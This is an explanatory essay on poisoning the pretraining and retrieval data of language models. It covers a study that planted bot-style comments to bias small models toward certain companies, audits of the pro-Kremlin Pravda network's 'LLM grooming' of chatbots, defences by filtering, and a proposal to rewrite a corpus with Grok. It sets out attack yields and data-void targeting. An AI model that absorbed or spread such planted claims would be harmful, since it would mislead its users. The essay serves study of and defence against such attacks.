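An outsider can plant text in training data without owning a website. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the effect of using automated software to post comments across the web. They inserted comments into saved pages from Common Crawl, without posting any online, and ran those pages through the filters that the Olmo 3 developers use.

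Only 3.4% of pages had comments. On those pages, 71.9% of the inserted comments remained after plain-text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language, quality and the like. At these rates, about 0.13% of the pages an attacker tried would end up poisoned in the corpus. To get 250 poisoned pages, the attacker would have to try about 190,000, of which roughly 6,500 would accept a comment, and software could easily do this.

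Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of the archive is more than Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's corpus (0.067%). But the attacker would reach 0.13% only by commenting on every page that allows comments, and the estimate doesn't account for the many comments that moderators and spam filters would remove.

To measure the effect on a model, the researchers planted preferences for Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. They trained five small models with different amounts of planted text. They then checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the planted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows how much this rate changed, in percentage points, compared with a model trained on clean text.

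| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% planted | Base model, 0.1% planted | Fine-tuned model, 0.001% planted | Fine-tuned model, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The number of planted comments seems to matter more than their share. The 709-million-parameter model at a 0.001% share and the 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% were trained on about the same amount of planted text, between 260,000 and 290,000 tokens. Their preferences moved by 11.1 and 9.5 points respectively, despite the tenfold difference in share. This fits the finding of Souly and colleagues, and it suggests that developers can't rely on a bigger corpus to dilute propaganda.

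However, it takes far more text to shift a preference than to plant a trigger phrase. For the largest model, even the lowest rate amounts to roughly 10,000 short comments in the corpus, and an attacker would have to post about 250,000 for that many to end up in it. There was also no rival campaign posting comments in favor of Renault.

Ordinary fine-tuning, which included nothing about these companies, then removed most of the effect. In the largest model, a 19-point change shrank to 2.6 points, which could be chance given how few test questions there were. So a chatbot's developer would probably remove much of a planted preference without knowing about it. But the models were tiny by current standards, and the test measured probabilities, not what a model would tell a user. Political positions might also last better than brand preferences, since Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's positions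 grew stronger in post-training.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots from outside is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. According to an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, the network had about 150 domains aimed at 49 countries and published 3.6 million articles in 2024 (the audit is reproduced in the AI Incident Database). Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites only republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Because hardly anyone reads the sites, the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that they were meant for machines to read, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

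In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Meduza used the term "training data" in its headline, but it quotes NewsGuard as writing that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data".

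A chatbot with web search can retrieve a Pravda article when the user asks a question, and it will stop repeating the article's claim once the search engine drops the page. If a model learned the claim in training, it will repeat it even with search switched off, until the developer retrains the model.

A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern and got 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Most of the answers with links questioned the claims or called them unverified, and only four used the links to support a falsehood.

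The researchers attribute the links to *data voids*, subjects on which a search finds few good sources. Of the 34 answers with links, 14 came from NewsGuard's own very specific prompts, and 20 from prompts that closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as one about biological laboratories in Armenia. Broad claims that journalists had already debunked produced no links. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. Counting those answers could explain part of the gap between 33% and 5%, but the two audits also used different chatbots and questions.

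Data voids explain the links better than they explain the false answers. Nearly all the links to Pravda came from Copilot, but Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Gemini may have found the claims on other sites, made up an answer that agreed with the question, or learned the claims in training. The researchers doubt that the chatbots made up the false answers, because different chatbots made the same mistakes, but a leading question could push several chatbots towards the same wrong answer.

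Neither audit can show whether the chatbots learned Pravda's claims in training. In an appendix, Alyukov and colleagues explain that all four chatbots had web search and that each system determined when to use it. A better test would turn search off and ask about Pravda claims published before the model's training data ends, along with similar invented claims that nobody had published. If the model accepted the published claims more often, it had probably learned them.

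Propagandists can also target a void deliberately. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may have chosen subjects with few legitimate sources, and Lawfare argues that both accidental and deliberate contamination occur. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network exploiting voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda translates almost everything. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without choosing them, so its lack of focus is little evidence of its aims.

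Voids can close quickly. UTS (2025) describes an informal retest in November 2025 of some of NewsGuard's prompts, including one about a story that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump. ChatGPT and Copilot called the story false and linked to fact-checkers. The publicity around NewsGuard's audit may have helped by giving the search tools better sources to find.

Since then, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) has reported finding the network's text in Common Crawl, along with signs that models have trained on it. Developers filter Common Crawl before training on it, so text found there may not reach a model, and a model that has trained on an article doesn't necessarily adopt its claims. There is good evidence that Pravda reaches chatbots through search, but nobody has measured how much it has changed what a model says without search.

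Some developers already filter out planted documents. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded the Pravda sites and other domains under EU sanctions, then filtered the remaining Russian-language text by topic. They added the second step because most Russian-language text online comes from Russia, where the law restricts what people can publish about the war.

Developers need this kind of filtering whatever their own sympathies. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four open models built on the same base but adapted for different language communities. It tested them in Ukrainian, Russian and English on ten Russian war narratives, such as denial of the killings at Bucha. In Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainians resisted the narratives least, and the one adapted for Russian speakers resisted them most. One possible reason is that adaptation in Ukrainian did little to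 change what the base model had learned from Russian text.

### Rewriting the whole corpus

On 20 June 2025, Elon Musk announced a plan that would go much further than adding documents. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* reports that xAI would use its next Grok model to rewrite that corpus, "adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain Grok on the result. Musk also asked X users for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true. In *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*, Ngo (2025) reports that Musk complained that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage".

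Rewriting the training text would remove the main obstacle to planting a claim, which is text that contradicts it. If the rewriting model changed every account of an event, the new model would learn only the changed version. The change would also be hard to detect from the new model's answers. Researchers have gotten Qwen to recall original accounts by questioning it, but this would not work on the new model because it would never have learned them.

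A large company could afford to rewrite a whole pretraining corpus. At the prices that Slocum and colleagues paid for synthetic documents, generating 5.9 trillion tokens, the amount used to pretrain Olmo 3, would cost between $5 million and $24 million. A stronger rewriting model would cost more. Accuracy is a greater difficulty, because the rewriting model would have to decide what counts as an error based on what it learned from the same uncorrected text. Its political lean would affect those decisions across the whole corpus.

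Developers already have models rewrite web text to improve its quality, but this can preserve planted claims because a fluent false statement looks like content worth keeping. When Graf and colleagues tested such rewriting, it removed artificial attacks such as gibberish but kept about two thirds of the planted claims about companies.

xAI released Grok 4 less than three weeks after Musk's announcement, which is far too little time to rewrite a corpus and pretrain a model on it. In October 2025 the company launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok. That is a rewritten reference work on a large scale, and any developer that collects web text could end up training on it, but it is not evidence that xAI has pretrained Grok on rewritten data. Nor is Grok 4.7's preference for Republican candidates, which could also come from post-training or the results of its web searches.

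The known evidence about Chinese developers' synthetic political text concerns post-training material, such as the text that DeepSeek allegedly had Claude write. None of it concerns planted documents, but outsiders couldn't see any that were in an unpublished corpus. Chinese developers may also have little need to write such documents, because the Chinese web already contains so much official text.
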